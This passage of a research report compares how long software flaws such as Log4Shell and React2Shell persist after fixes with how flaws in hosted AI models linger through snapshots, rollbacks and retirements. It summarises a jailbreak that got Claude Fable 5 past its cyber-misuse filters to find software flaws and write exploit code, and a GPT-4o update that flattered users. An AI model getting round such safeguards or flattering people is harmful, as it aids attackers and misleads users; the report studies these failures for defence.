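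Tanaka and colleagues also found that packages that delivered the fix in a minor maintenance release took a median of 10 days, compared with 109 days for those that delivered it in a major new version. Packages with longer gaps between releases tended to be slower too (correlation 0.43). A maintainer who has to combine a security fix with many other changes can't publish it quickly. Customers who can only get a fix for an AI model by moving to its next generation face much the same problem.

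### Vulnerable downloads

Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, can see which versions of Log4j people download. According to HEAL Security's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software*, a summary of a news report, 41% of downloads between 4 February and 10 March 2022 were of versions older than 2.15.0. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) puts the vulnerable share in 2025 at about 13%, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. That decline averages out to a halving about every two years, although two readings are too few to show how steadily the share fell.

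Among the ten countries with the most developers, the vulnerable share of downloads in 2025 ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 28% in China and 29% in India. Sonatype attributes the continued downloads of vulnerable versions partly to developers' habit of copying build files, including old version numbers, from one project to the next. A flaw can enter a new program this way years after the fix, without anyone having chosen the old version.

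Downloads are a poor measure of how many programs are vulnerable. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) found that the three largest cloud companies accounted for more than 86% of Maven Central's downloads, but only about a third of the internet addresses using it. Automated build systems often fetch the same files repeatedly. Suppose one team's build system fetches Log4j 50 times a day, while another team built its program once in 2021 and still runs it. The first team adds more than 18,000 downloads to the 2025 total and the second adds none.

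The download figures therefore omit programs that nobody rebuilds, which are the ones most likely to contain an old Log4j. Other downloads inflate the figures, including those by researchers and attackers testing vulnerable versions. The same report describes repeated automated downloads from AI model hubs, so download counts for open-weight models need similar caution.

People can still download vulnerable versions of Log4j from Maven Central. The provider of a hosted AI model can stop people from getting a flawed version by shutting it down.

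### Scans of applications

Security companies can also examine the programs their customers run. Slater-Robins, in *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*, cites data that one of them, Veracode, published in December 2023 on more than 38,000 applications from nearly 3,900 organisations. Of these applications, 2.8% used versions of Log4j with the original Log4Shell flaw. A further 3.8% used version 2.17.0, which has a later flaw, and 32% used Log4j 1.x, an older generation.

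The article's percentages don't support its description of all 3,900 organisations as using vulnerable versions. Together they cover only 38.6% of the applications, so the 38,000 must be the whole sample. About 1,060 applications would then have had Log4Shell itself. Even if each belonged to a different organisation, at most about 27% of the organisations would have been affected.

The figure for Log4j 1.x may be more relevant to AI models than the one for Log4Shell. Support for Log4j 1.x ended in 2015, and its users can remove its known flaws only by switching to Log4j 2 or another logging library, which may mean rewriting code. Eight years later, almost a third of the applications in the sample hadn't switched. A developer who fixes a model's flaw only in the next generation asks customers for a similar migration, though those using a hosted model must switch before it shuts down.

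The second company, Contrast Security, monitors applications while they run. In late 2024 it found vulnerable versions of Log4j in 12% of Java applications. That is more than four times the 2.8% that Veracode found a year earlier, a gap too large to interpret as a change over time. Contrast may also have counted versions with other Log4j flaws, and the two companies have different customers.

### Why the figures disagree

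| Source | What it counts | Share still vulnerable | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* | Maven libraries, judged by their latest version | 65% after 3 months, 50% after 308 days | Includes abandoned libraries, ignores users who stay on old versions |
| *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* | GitHub projects that use log4j-core | 40% after 15 months | Includes projects that may no longer run anywhere |
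| Tanaka and colleagues | Direct dependents that eventually updated | 27% after 3 months, 5% after a year | Leaves out packages that never updated |
| HEAL Security | Downloads of Log4j | 41% in early 2022 | Counts repeated downloads, misses programs that nobody rebuilds |
| Sonatype | Downloads of Log4j | 13% in 2025 | The same |
| Slater-Robins, citing Veracode | Applications that a security company scanned | 2.8% in late 2023 | Covers organisations that have their code checked |
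| Slater-Robins, citing Contrast Security | Java applications monitored while running | 12% in late 2024 | May include other Log4j flaws |

After three months, 65% of the libraries in the Maven study were still affected, but only 27% of the packages studied by Tanaka and colleagues had yet to update. The second group excludes indirect dependents and packages that never updated, which make up most of those that stay affected longest.

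The gap between the 40% of GitHub projects and Veracode's 2.8% is harder to explain. Part of it arises because Veracode included applications that use Log4j 1.x, which is separate from log4j-core. Without those applications, its figure would be about 4%. The rest is probably due to differences between the samples, since an organisation that has a security company check its code is more likely to patch it than the owner of a neglected GitHub project.

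Counting organisations instead of programs would change the figures again, as it did for patching times. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that 87% of organisations were running software with at least one known exploitable flaw of any kind, but only 40% of individual services had one.

For a flaw in an AI model, the most useful figure would be the share of products in active use that still depend on the flawed version. Application scans come closest, but they cover a selected group of customers, and the companies that publish them sell security tools. The Maven study covers a whole public repository and explains its method in far more detail, but it measures whether developers have made a safe version available. A product could stay vulnerable for longer than the study's 308 days if its owner never installs updates, or for less time if its owner overrode the vulnerable version in the first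 week.

The counts based on version numbers also miss temporary defences. Some organisations deleted the vulnerable part of Log4j from their copies, blocked suspicious requests or stopped their servers from contacting unknown machines. A company might likewise put a filter in front of a flawed AI model. The flaw and the model's name in the company's code would remain, but at least some attacks would no longer work.

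### The ten-year forecast

In July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in systems for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". This forecast is hard to disprove because it doesn't specify how many copies would remain, so even one in 2032 would make it true.

It also looks likely to hold under a stricter test. If the vulnerable share of downloads kept halving every two years, it would still be about 1.5% at the end of 2031, ten years after the disclosure. At 2025's download volume, that would be more than 4 million vulnerable downloads a year. The patch curves in the earlier sections flattened over time, so the true figure could well be higher. Sonatype's 2026 report found that vulnerable versions of open-source components in general were still being downloaded on a large scale after fixes existed,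 and attributed this to inertia and unclear responsibility.

When the Board finished its review, it knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, and it found that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts expected. It was cautious about this finding because many organisations kept no record of such attacks and few had to report them. Attackers were still probing for Log4Shell in late 2024, when some of the applications that Contrast monitored were receiving more than 4,000 probes a month.

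## Comparisons and field experiments: what makes patching faster or slower

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were among the most publicised software flaws on record, so owners may have patched them faster than usual. Comparing them with other flaws shows roughly how unusual they were. Researchers have also studied what gets owners to patch sooner, including in one randomised experiment.

### How other flaws compare

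*Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem*, the source of Log4Shell's 308-day half-life, applies the same analysis to every Java flaw it could match to particular library versions, 1,861 in total. On the day of disclosure, 82.22% of the flaws affected more than half of the libraries downstream of them. By 1 April 2023, when the data end, 58.73% still did, which is about 71% of those that started above half. Log4Shell had fallen below half by then, so it was one of the quicker flaws to be patched. The comparison favours it slightly, because some of the other flaws had become public only shortly before the data end.

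Only about 9% of the flaws had died out, meaning that the latest version of every downstream library was safe. A single abandoned library is enough to keep a flaw from meeting that standard, but abandoned libraries can't explain why 39% of the flaws were still getting into new releases in the final month of the data. Developers also tended to deal with flaws either quickly or hardly at all, so an average half-life would describe rather few real flaws.

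*Understanding Software Vulnerabilities in the Maven Ecosystem* (Rabbi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer mean fix time of 4.4 years, measured from the first release that contained the flaw to the same library's release of a version without it. This figure is no guide to remediation lag, because it includes the years when nobody knew about the flaw and excludes the time users then took to update. By this measure, Heartbleed lasted about two years and Log4Shell about eight. Earlier research on npm, which the paper cites, measured discovery and repair separately. It found that flaws stayed undiscovered for a median of 26 months and that developers then fixed them in a median of 11 days.

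Rabbi and colleagues also found that 341 of 3,518 flaws (9.7%) were still present in the latest release of the affected library. These flaws had existed for 11.3 years on average, and users could not remove them by updating to a newer release.

### A year of React2Shell

React2Shell, a flaw that became public on 3 December 2025, allows a comparison outside Java. It affected React, a widely used library for building websites, which also underlies the framework Next.js. A stranger could run code on a server that used certain React components by sending it a single web request. Like Log4Shell, the flaw got the maximum severity score of 10. Its fix also had to reach applications through other software, and Microsoft warned developers to make sure that updates to their frameworks included the corrected React packages. Developers then had to rebuild their applications and put the new versions online.

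The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, published several counts of vulnerable addresses. An early count was 77,000, according to ThaiCERT's *“React2Shell” Vulnerability Actively Exploited* (2025). On 8 December the count was more than 165,000, according to CyberScoop. It was higher because Shadowserver had improved its scanning, as Cybersecurity News' *Over 644,000 Domains Exposed to Critical React Server Components Vulnerability* explains, so only the later counts are worth comparing. By 31 December about 90,300 were left, according to The Hacker News' *RondoDox Botnet Exploits Critical React2Shell Flaw to Hijack IoT Devices* (2026).

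That is a fall of 45% in 23 days, or a halving about every 26 days. With Heartbleed, the vulnerable share of HTTPS hosts across the internet fell by 57% in the first 14 days of scanning. React2Shell gave attackers more power than Heartbleed, and they were using it within a day, but owners patched it at about the pace Eschelbeck had found for critical flaws in 2003. The React2Shell rate is based on only two counts, though, and further changes to the scanner could have distorted them.

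Attackers were still finding many vulnerable servers a year later. Between 9 and 19 November 2026, one hacker used React2Shell to steal more than 50,000 passwords, access keys and other credentials from at least 19,000 machines, according to Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants*. The attack hit more than 400 organisations, according to Arghire's *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (2026).

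The hacker found targets by checking the public logs of newly issued website certificates every three minutes, so some victims had probably just put a new site online with a long-outdated version of Next.js. Others may only have renewed the certificate of an old site. As with the last servers vulnerable to Heartbleed, it is hard to tell old sites that were never patched from new ones set up with outdated software.

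### Which way publicity biases the two cases

Publicity probably sped up patching for both Heartbleed and Log4Shell. Heartbleed's half-life of under two days was far shorter than that of ordinary flaws, and Java developers removed even Log4Shell sooner than most flaws. In this respect the two are optimistic precedents for AI models, because a less dramatic flaw, such as a tendency to get the dose of one drug wrong, would get far less attention.

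However, what makes a flaw famous can also affect how quickly it is patched. Log4Shell got so much attention partly because developers had built Log4j into so many other programs, which also made the flaw slow to remove. An obscure flaw in a component that few programs use may be easy to fix. This overlap probably matters less for Heartbleed, because most site owners could install the patch directly.

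A flaw from 2008 offers a partial check on the effect of publicity. A bug in the version of OpenSSL that came with Debian, a free operating system, left so little randomness in its encryption keys that only a few hundred thousand were possible, few enough for an attacker to list them all. Owners of affected systems had to install a patch and then replace every weak key.

Durumeric and colleagues compared the Heartbleed scans with daily scans that other researchers had used to track those replacements. To make the two sets comparable, they counted all servers that showed the same certificate as one owner, which gave about 41,200 owners for Debian and 100,900 for Heartbleed. They measured both groups from 8.7 days after disclosure. Owners patched Heartbleed somewhat faster than the earlier group had replaced weak keys, and the gap kept growing. Durumeric and colleagues think publicity helped,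 though they acknowledge that the causes are hard to determine.

A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that installing a patch is less work than replacing a key and certificate. When Durumeric and colleagues compared certificate replacement after Heartbleed and after the Debian weak-key flaw, the Heartbleed group was slower, despite the publicity. A site with a weak Debian key was certainly exposed, whereas a site that had run the flawed OpenSSL might not have lost its key. The comparison is better evidence that owners act when the job is small and the danger is definite than that they respond to headlines. It also leaves out the first week, when the headlines probably mattered most.

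### Emailing the people responsible

Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, Durumeric and colleagues began emailing the operators of networks that still had vulnerable machines. They did so in two waves, which let them test whether the emails worked.

The researchers started from a full scan on 24 April 2014 that had found 588,686 vulnerable hosts. They excluded printers, cameras and similar devices, because many of these had no fix available. They also excluded about 60,000 hosts registered to Amazon and to RIPE, the European address registry, because neither managed the machines itself. That left roughly 150,000 hosts. They looked up the email addresses that the hosts' network operators had registered for abuse reports and split these contacts at random into two groups. Group A got an email on 28 April and Group B on 7 May, so Group B served as the control group until then. The email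 listed the vulnerable hosts on the operator's network, explained the flaw and linked to a repair guide.

The researchers retested the hosts every eight hours and considered that a contact had started patching once at least one listed host was safe.

| Time since the first emails | Group A, contacts that had started patching | Group B, not yet emailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

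After eight days, Group A's share was 12.7 percentage points higher than Group B's, a relative difference of 47%. That is about one extra contact in eight. With more than 2,000 contacts in each group, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Group B caught up after receiving its own emails, and both groups levelled off at around 57%.

The number of machines patched may have risen by much less than 47%, because a contact with 500 vulnerable hosts counted as a success after fixing one. Since everyone eventually got an email, the experiment also can't show whether the emails raised the final level of patching or only made it happen sooner. The researchers also left out the devices most likely to stay vulnerable for years. However, at least 197 of the 2,308 emails to Group A never arrived, so the effect on people who received one was probably a little larger.

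A small follow-up survey suggests why the emails helped. All 17 operators who answered already knew about Heartbleed and had done some patching. The machines they had not patched were usually ones they did not control directly or ones their own scans had missed. So the emails probably helped by listing the vulnerable machines rather than by warning about the bug. The provider of a hosted AI model could send customers a similar list, showing which of their programs still call a flawed snapshot, but nobody could compile one for the users of a downloaded model.

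Durumeric and colleagues wondered whether the emails had worked only because Heartbleed was so well known. Li, a member of the team, later tested notifications for less famous problems, including hijacked websites and exposed industrial control systems. He concluded in *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (2019) that such notices can get administrators to act in those cases too.

### Version ranges and the Ranger tool

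Emails help owners who have overlooked a machine more than they help developers who have pinned an old version and worry that a new one will break the program. Specifying a range of versions would let a program pick up the patch automatically, but Java developers hardly ever do this. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* reports that 1.02% of dependencies use a range, although its own counts (637,783 out of 82.7 million) give 0.77%.

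Of those ranges, 29,556 covered a library with known flaws. More than half of the versions inside them were vulnerable, but Maven normally picks the newest version in a range, and in about 90% of cases that one was safe. But 99.21% of the ranges that ended up safe had no upper limit, such as "version 1.1 or later", so they also let in the next major version, which may drop functions that the program needs. A range also has no effect on a program until someone rebuilds it.

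Developers can instead override the version of an indirect dependency by hand. The researchers found 295,951 build files that did this for libraries with known flaws. In 87% of them, the developers had avoided at least one flaw, but only 14% of the files had no vulnerable overrides.

The same researchers built a tool, Ranger, to get the benefit of a version range without the breakage. Ranger takes a pinned version of a library and collects the other versions, discarding any that bring in more known flaws. It then rejects any version that changes a function the program calls. Finally, it runs the program's tests on the remaining versions and turns those that pass into a range.

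In a trial on 252 GitHub projects with a vulnerable log4j-core, Ranger produced a safe range for 160, or 63%. The researchers checked the failures by hand and found a possible range for 11 more projects, but none for the other 81, about a third of the total. Even for a fix as urgent as Log4j's, many programs apparently could not take the new version without other changes.

A larger test simulated what would have happened if developers had immediately adopted Ranger's ranges in all 11,822 affected releases they published after Log4Shell became public. Fixing only the direct dependents cut the number of affected releases by 46%. When the simulation continued through ten levels of dependencies, Ranger succeeded in 76% of its attempts, but 90% of the releases became safe because each repaired library passed the fix on to others. The 90% is an upper limit, because developers who ignored Log4Shell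 for months would probably have ignored Ranger's suggestions too.

An AI model has no list of functions to compare, so a tool like Ranger would have to rely on the last step, testing. A customer with few tests of the model's behaviour would have little evidence to judge by.

### When someone else installs the update

Chrome is the closest software equivalent to a hosted model, because Google sends out updates and most users do nothing. Nearly all actively used copies are up to date within three weeks of a release, but copies that people rarely open can lag for months. A hosted model has no copies on users' machines, so an alias should move its users to a new version faster than Chrome does.

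However, everyone then has to wait for the provider. Three hosting companies with many Heartbleed-vulnerable machines patched 29%, 60% and 43% of them within a single eight-hour period, but not until 22 April, fifteen days after the patch came out. If the companies managed the servers, their customers could do little in the meantime.

A central fix can also go wrong for everyone at once. Cloudflare rushed out a filter to block React2Shell attacks on the sites it protects, and the change caused a major outage, according to Verma (2025), in *Critical Web Vulnerability ‘React2Shell’ Now Actively Exploited, 77,000+ Servers Still Exposed*. If site owners had updated their own copies of React, a faulty update would have broken sites one at a time. A customer who pins a model snapshot is protected from this kind of accident but stays exposed to known flaws for longer.

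### Deadlines and workload

Governments have tried to speed up patching with orders and laws. In December 2021 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave civilian federal agencies six days to patch, protect or remove internet-facing systems affected by Log4Shell. For React2Shell, it first set a deadline of 26 December 2025, then moved it up to 12 December as attacks increased, according to ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability crisis escalates* (2025). Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. This may get warnings out sooner, but it doesn't require customers to install patches, and it is too new for there to be evidence of its effect.

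Evidence on the American deadlines is also thin. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* covers four years of patching at 10,000 organisations, for flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited. The share still open after 7 days and after 30 days rose over that time. This is not a fair test of the deadlines, because they bind only federal agencies and most of the organisations were probably exempt. The number of critical flaws also grew 6.5-fold, so the same staff may have been patching more flaws and still falling behind.

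AI is now adding to that workload. By June 2026 Anthropic had used its models to find and report 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and developers had patched 97 of them, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026). Many of the reports were probably only weeks old, so the low share is weak evidence of how many flaws developers will eventually fix. But someone has to read each report and decide whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said his project was getting security reports at twice the rate of a year earlier.

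## Code repositories: how applications leave a retired hosted model

When a hosted AI model has a flaw, the provider can change what runs on its own machines, or turn the model off, without waiting for customers to install an update. But a customer who has pinned a snapshot usually has to edit a program to stop using it, and public code repositories record the dates of many such edits.

### Fixes that reach everyone at once

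Repointing an alias to a newer model is the least disruptive central fix. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to a model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the alias's introduction on 28 May 2026 and its moves to newer snapshots on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Programs that used the alias switched without work by their developers, although they could wait up to two months for a routine update. OpenAI recommends its numbered models for live products, so many of the most important programs probably don't use this alias.

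A provider can sometimes also repair a model without changing its name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 with an image-encoding bug that made them worse at understanding pictures. Three days later it fixed the bug for everyone using those names and advised affected customers to rerun their tests. The fault was probably in software that prepares images for the models, not in their weights. A provider can fix that kind of fault with an ordinary patch, and hosting removes the remediation lag.

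If an update introduced the flaw, the provider can go back to the previous version. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline. The company began sending the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, feedback had convinced staff that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

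OpenAI had therefore removed the faulty update for every ChatGPT user about four days after the rollout finished. It could do this only because it still had an earlier version without the new behaviour. Going back to an earlier version would not fix a weakness that every version shares, such as prompt injection. The update's sycophancy was also easy to notice once people used the model. OpenAI had missed it before launch because it had no deployment test for sycophancy and trusted its other test results over the doubts of some expert testers.

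Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 even faster in 2026, but the repair took longer. It had released the model on 9 June with filters meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards. They used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

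In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

Anthropic mentions no change to the model's weights, so the weakness probably remains behind the filter. An attacker with an independent 1% chance of success on each try would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Still, a filter like this is closer to the temporary defences against Log4Shell than to a patch.

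Anthropic also disputes that there was much to fix, though it has an obvious interest in that view. It found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and it objected to recalling a widely used commercial model over a narrow jailbreak. The case is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a hosted model almost immediately, but weaker evidence of how serious a flaw must be before a provider does so, because a government forced this withdrawal.

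### How long a snapshot stays available

Most shutdowns are routine. Anthropic, for example, retires old models to free capacity for new ones. Customers normally get a warning, but how far in advance varies a lot.

OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice before retiring a model, or three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. If a safety concern requires a faster shutdown, the company would still give "as much notice as reasonably possible", according to an August 2026 edition of its *Deprecations*.

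The GPT-4o snapshot dated 6 August 2024 will have been available for 891 days when it shuts down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced the date on 14 October 2026, giving 92 days' notice, about half the promised minimum. On 30 October, a user complained in a thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". The thread still had no replies more than two weeks later.

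OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice in its list of retirements or in its changelog. The safety exception would allow it, but a safety problem seems unlikely because OpenAI gave the same date to five snapshots from two model families and left them all running for another three months. It also gave several speech models only about three months' notice that October. Cost-cutting, or a mistake in applying the policy, would explain the short notice at least as well. Whatever the reason, customers can't rely on getting six months' notice.

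Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. A 2025 edition promised at least six months, with a qualification in a footnote. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for the retirements it announced in the first half of 2025, but every notice since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days. Anthropic also says it doesn't expect to retire each active model before a given date, usually a year after release.

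The table counts a snapshot's lifetime from the date in its name, which may differ slightly from its public release.

| Snapshot | Notice (days) | Lifetime until shutdown (days) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 6 August 2024 | 92 | 891 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 183 | 491 |
| Claude Haiku 3, 7 March 2024 | 60 | 774 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | 61 | 427 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | 61 | 365 |

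A flaw found soon after release could therefore persist for one to two and a half years unless the provider takes special action. The 2025 snapshots in this table have much shorter lifetimes than the 2024 ones, which limits how long such a flaw can last.

Google's shutdown dates are less predictable. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how developers respond to retirements, reports that Google publishes an earliest shutdown date when it releases a model and sets the exact date later. Google has moved such dates, as in April 2026 for the Gemini 2.5 models on its cloud platform. It can shut down preview models much faster. On 11 November 2025, it listed two video models for shutdown the next day and two image models for shutdown three days later.

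A model can have several shutdown dates when cloud companies resell it. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on Azure, has promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring generally available models, and it retires them region by region. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate. A flawed model can therefore remain available on one platform after another has retired it. Retirement may not be permanent either, because Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again.

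### When developers changed the model name

Kim searched GitHub commits (saved changes to a project's code) to find when developers of open-source applications replaced a retired model. The 22 searches covered 2024 to September 2026 and combined the names of retired models and services with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate". They returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 repositories.

Kim then matched the commits to a list of 46 official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A commit counted only if its message named the retired model and contained a verb such as "replace" or "remove". Many commits switched to a model that the provider later retired, for example from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0, and Kim excluded those that a filter could catch. That left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down.

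To check the matching, two graduate researchers in Kim's group separately read 300 of the commits. They agreed closely on most questions but judged only 62% of the matched commits to be genuine migrations. Many of the rest were updates to documentation or to lists of available models. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after, so Kim gave less weight to the kinds of commit that the researchers most often rejected. This raised the share of migrations made after shutdown from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79 to 84%.

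The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the developers who were late, 9% migrated within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

A shutdown can leave an application unaffected if nobody is using it or if it had already stopped calling the model. The two readers classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to something that had broken. Another 45% looked like planned changes with no breakage mentioned, and 14% tidied lists of models. The abstract of Kim's paper therefore overstates the finding by describing the 82% as changes made after the application had started failing. Perhaps a third of all the migrations, or somewhat more, were clearly repairs after a shutdown.

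### How much notice helped

Kim estimates that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice of the shutdowns in the data. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, and only 13% of migrations from it came after shutdown.

The individual retirements don't follow the pattern as closely as this comparison suggests. The shares below are Kim's raw figures, before the adjustment for false matches, which is why the Assistants API is listed at 14%.

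| Retirement | Notice (days) | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

On a simple average, 89% of migrations were late across Kim's six Anthropic retirements, compared with 77% across five OpenAI retirements with 179 to 234 days' notice. Six months' notice seems to have helped somewhat, but most developers were still late. The effect appears stronger in Kim's statistical model, where each doubling of the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by a little over 60%.

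Much of the evidence that longer notice goes with fewer late migrations comes from the Assistants API. Across the retirements in Kim, the rank correlation between notice and lateness is −0.53, where −1 would mean that longer notice always went with fewer late migrations. Without the Assistants API, the correlation weakens to about −0.3 for the 11 other retirements with individual figures. Kim also points out that leaving this service meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead. A year's notice may well work better than six months, but we can't tell how much better from one unusual retirement.

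A firm shutdown date seems to matter too. After three of Anthropic's shutdowns, the weekly number of fixes jumped to 25 times its earlier level. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and migrations stayed fairly steady at 23 to 29 a week from February to July, with no rush around either date.

### Small changes, made late

Most migrations were easy to code. Kim sorted the applications by what the changed files contained. Some only send text to a model, some let it use tools, and some have it search stored documents before answering.

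| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines added | Migrations after shutdown (raw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Lets the model use tools | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Searches stored documents | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Nearly three quarters of developers made the change late, even when it took six lines. Developers of larger applications were no later than others, so the amount of code probably did not cause the delays. With Log4Shell, by contrast, many Java developers had to wait for another library or found that the new version broke their programs. The line counts leave out the work of testing a new model. They are also weak evidence about fine-tuned applications in general, because only 62 migrations involved them.

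Developers had to edit source code in 94% of the migrations, which Kim takes as a sign that they had written the model's name directly into the program. About a quarter involved changing the name in three or more files. Some applications sent their requests through an extra layer of software that makes models easier to swap, but 70% of their migrations were also late.

Experience didn't make developers noticeably more punctual. Kim found 85 repositories that went through two or more retirements, and 73% of their migrations were late at the first retirement, the same share as at later ones. The group is too small to rule out a modest improvement in punctuality. Developers did recover faster at later retirements, after a median of 22 days instead of 45.

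Some developers may never have seen the retirement warning. Providers email the account that created an access key, and that account may belong to a contractor who has since left. In several commit messages, developers say they learned of the retirement from an error. In about 8% of genuine migrations, the application had hidden the error, as in a dog-identification program that answered "Golden Retriever" to every picture.

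### What the commits can't measure

Kim's 82% is a share of recorded migrations, so it can't serve as a survival curve for applications. A survival curve would need to start with every application that used a model on the day of the announcement. Kim's data leave out projects that never migrated, much as the study by Tanaka and colleagues left out packages that never updated. Including those projects would make the results look worse.

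Other gaps probably make developers look slower than they are. One of Kim's search terms was the error message that a retired model produces, which appears more often after a shutdown. A developer who switched early to get a better model might have named only the new one in the commit message, so the search would have missed that commit. It would also miss companies that keep the model's name in a server setting, since changing the setting needs no commit. Including these companies would lower the 94%, and they may be better organised in other ways.

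GitHub also contains many hobby projects and demonstrations, which could skew the results. To check for this, Kim removed lists of models and similar projects, then compared the rest by number of stars. Between 80% and 82% of migrations were late in every group. This suggests that the finding holds for popular open-source code, but a bank's private software could still be quite different.

More importantly, Kim measured how developers responded to a retirement rather than a safety warning. A retiring model works until its last day, so a busy developer loses nothing by waiting until the day before. A safety warning is a reason to leave at once but may come without a deadline. Developers might respond faster because of the danger, or they might ignore the warning because the model still appears to work. Owners of servers affected by Heartbleed moved quickly, but they had a patch that was meant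 to leave everything else unchanged, which a customer switching models lacks.

The 39-day median also means something different from the patching delays in earlier sections. Patching Heartbleed 39 days late left a server vulnerable for 39 more days, whereas leaving a retired model 39 days late results, at worst, in a broken application, because the flawed model has been shut down. Those 39 days therefore don't add to the flaw's lifetime, unless the customer used another platform or had bought dedicated capacity to keep the model running.

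The late migrations suggest that many customers keep using a model until the provider turns it off. For them, the shutdown date largely determines how long a known flaw lasts.

### A live flaw or a broken product

If a provider learns of a serious flaw in a snapshot and can fix the flaw only in a newer model, its main options have different drawbacks.

| Provider's choice | What happens to the flaw | What happens to customers' products |
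|---|---|---|
| Shut the snapshot down with notice | Stays live for customers who wait | Work until the date, then fail if nobody has changed them |
| Shut it down immediately | Ends at once | Nearly all fail |
| Send requests to a newer model | Ends at once if the newer model lacks it | Mostly keep working, but may behave differently |
| Put a filter around the snapshot | Becomes harder to trigger | Keep working, with some harmless requests blocked |

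Kim recommends longer notice because it is associated with fewer late migrations. This is sensible for an ordinary retirement, but when a model is retired because of a dangerous flaw, longer notice also gives customers more time to keep using it. With 60 days' notice, the exposure ends within two months, but most recorded migrations happen after the shutdown. With a year's notice, far fewer are late, but products whose owners wait can keep using the flawed model for a year.

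An immediate shutdown has the opposite effect. If 1,000 applications failed at once and their developers fixed them at the pace Kim found for late migrations, 730 would still be broken after a month and 450 after three months. Owners of busy commercial products would surely react faster, since many of the GitHub projects may have had nobody waiting for a repair. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 is a mild test, because the model had been out for only three days and few customers can have built much on it. Suspending a two-year-old snapshot would probably break far more products.

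Redirecting requests from a retired model to a newer one is an appealing compromise, but it exposes customers who pinned a snapshot to the different, untested behaviour they were trying to avoid. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google was due to start automatically sending requests for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash to version 1.2 on 3 December 2026, and to charge the newer version's prices. Microsoft automatically upgrades some deployments in its government cloud when it retires a model.

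A program redirected to a replacement model can also fail outright. Many developers set a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and some newer Claude models reject requests that set it to anything but the default. The replacement may also have its own flaws. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer objected to losing a speech model, citing complaints that its successor didn't follow instructions properly.

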